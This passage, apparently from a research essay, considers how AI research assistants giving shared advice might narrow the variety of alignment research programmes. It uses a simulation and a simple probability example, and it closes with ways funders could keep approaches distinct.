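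The personalized AI is very idealized, because it has complete information about each researcher's strategy and can predict exactly what a change will do. A version that made mistakes did only slightly worse. Real teams would have to write down a lot of tacit knowledge before an assistant could tailor its advice so closely. The simulated researchers also see at once whether advice has improved their results, so bad advice wastes only one round. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether advice has helped, and may build on bad advice for years.

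### A field with several research programmes

Applying the simulation to alignment is an inference, since nobody has measured how AI advice affects which problems alignment researchers choose. Narrow experts are likely to gain from AI advice at first. But questions like the one about concealment are hard to separate into parts, and shared advice did worst on such problems in the simulation.

A small field also has few programmes to lose. Suppose ten programmes each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, which gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If shared advice led researchers to merge them into five, that chance would fall to 41%, unless the extra people nearly doubled each programme's chance, to 19%. They might do so in engineering-heavy work, but not in conceptual research if Soares is right that alignment researchers' efforts don't add together. The loss would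 be smaller if the programmes already shared assumptions, because they would then tend to fail together.

On the other hand, AI makes experiments cheap enough for small groups to try unpopular ideas. A programme with eight people could afford a team of agents like Anthropic's even if it couldn't hire eight engineers. But work on agent foundations usually has no score for agents to improve. Cheap experiments could therefore increase variety among empirical programmes while leaving theorists further behind.

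Funders could also impose variety by assigning people or agents to different approaches. When Anthropic's researchers tried this with agents, vague directions kept the approaches varied, but the effect of detailed starting ideas soon wore off. People might also return to similar approaches if they all consulted the same assistant and competed for the same grants. To prevent that, funders would have to judge each programme partly on whether its approach was still distinct, and keep supporting it even if others produced results faster.
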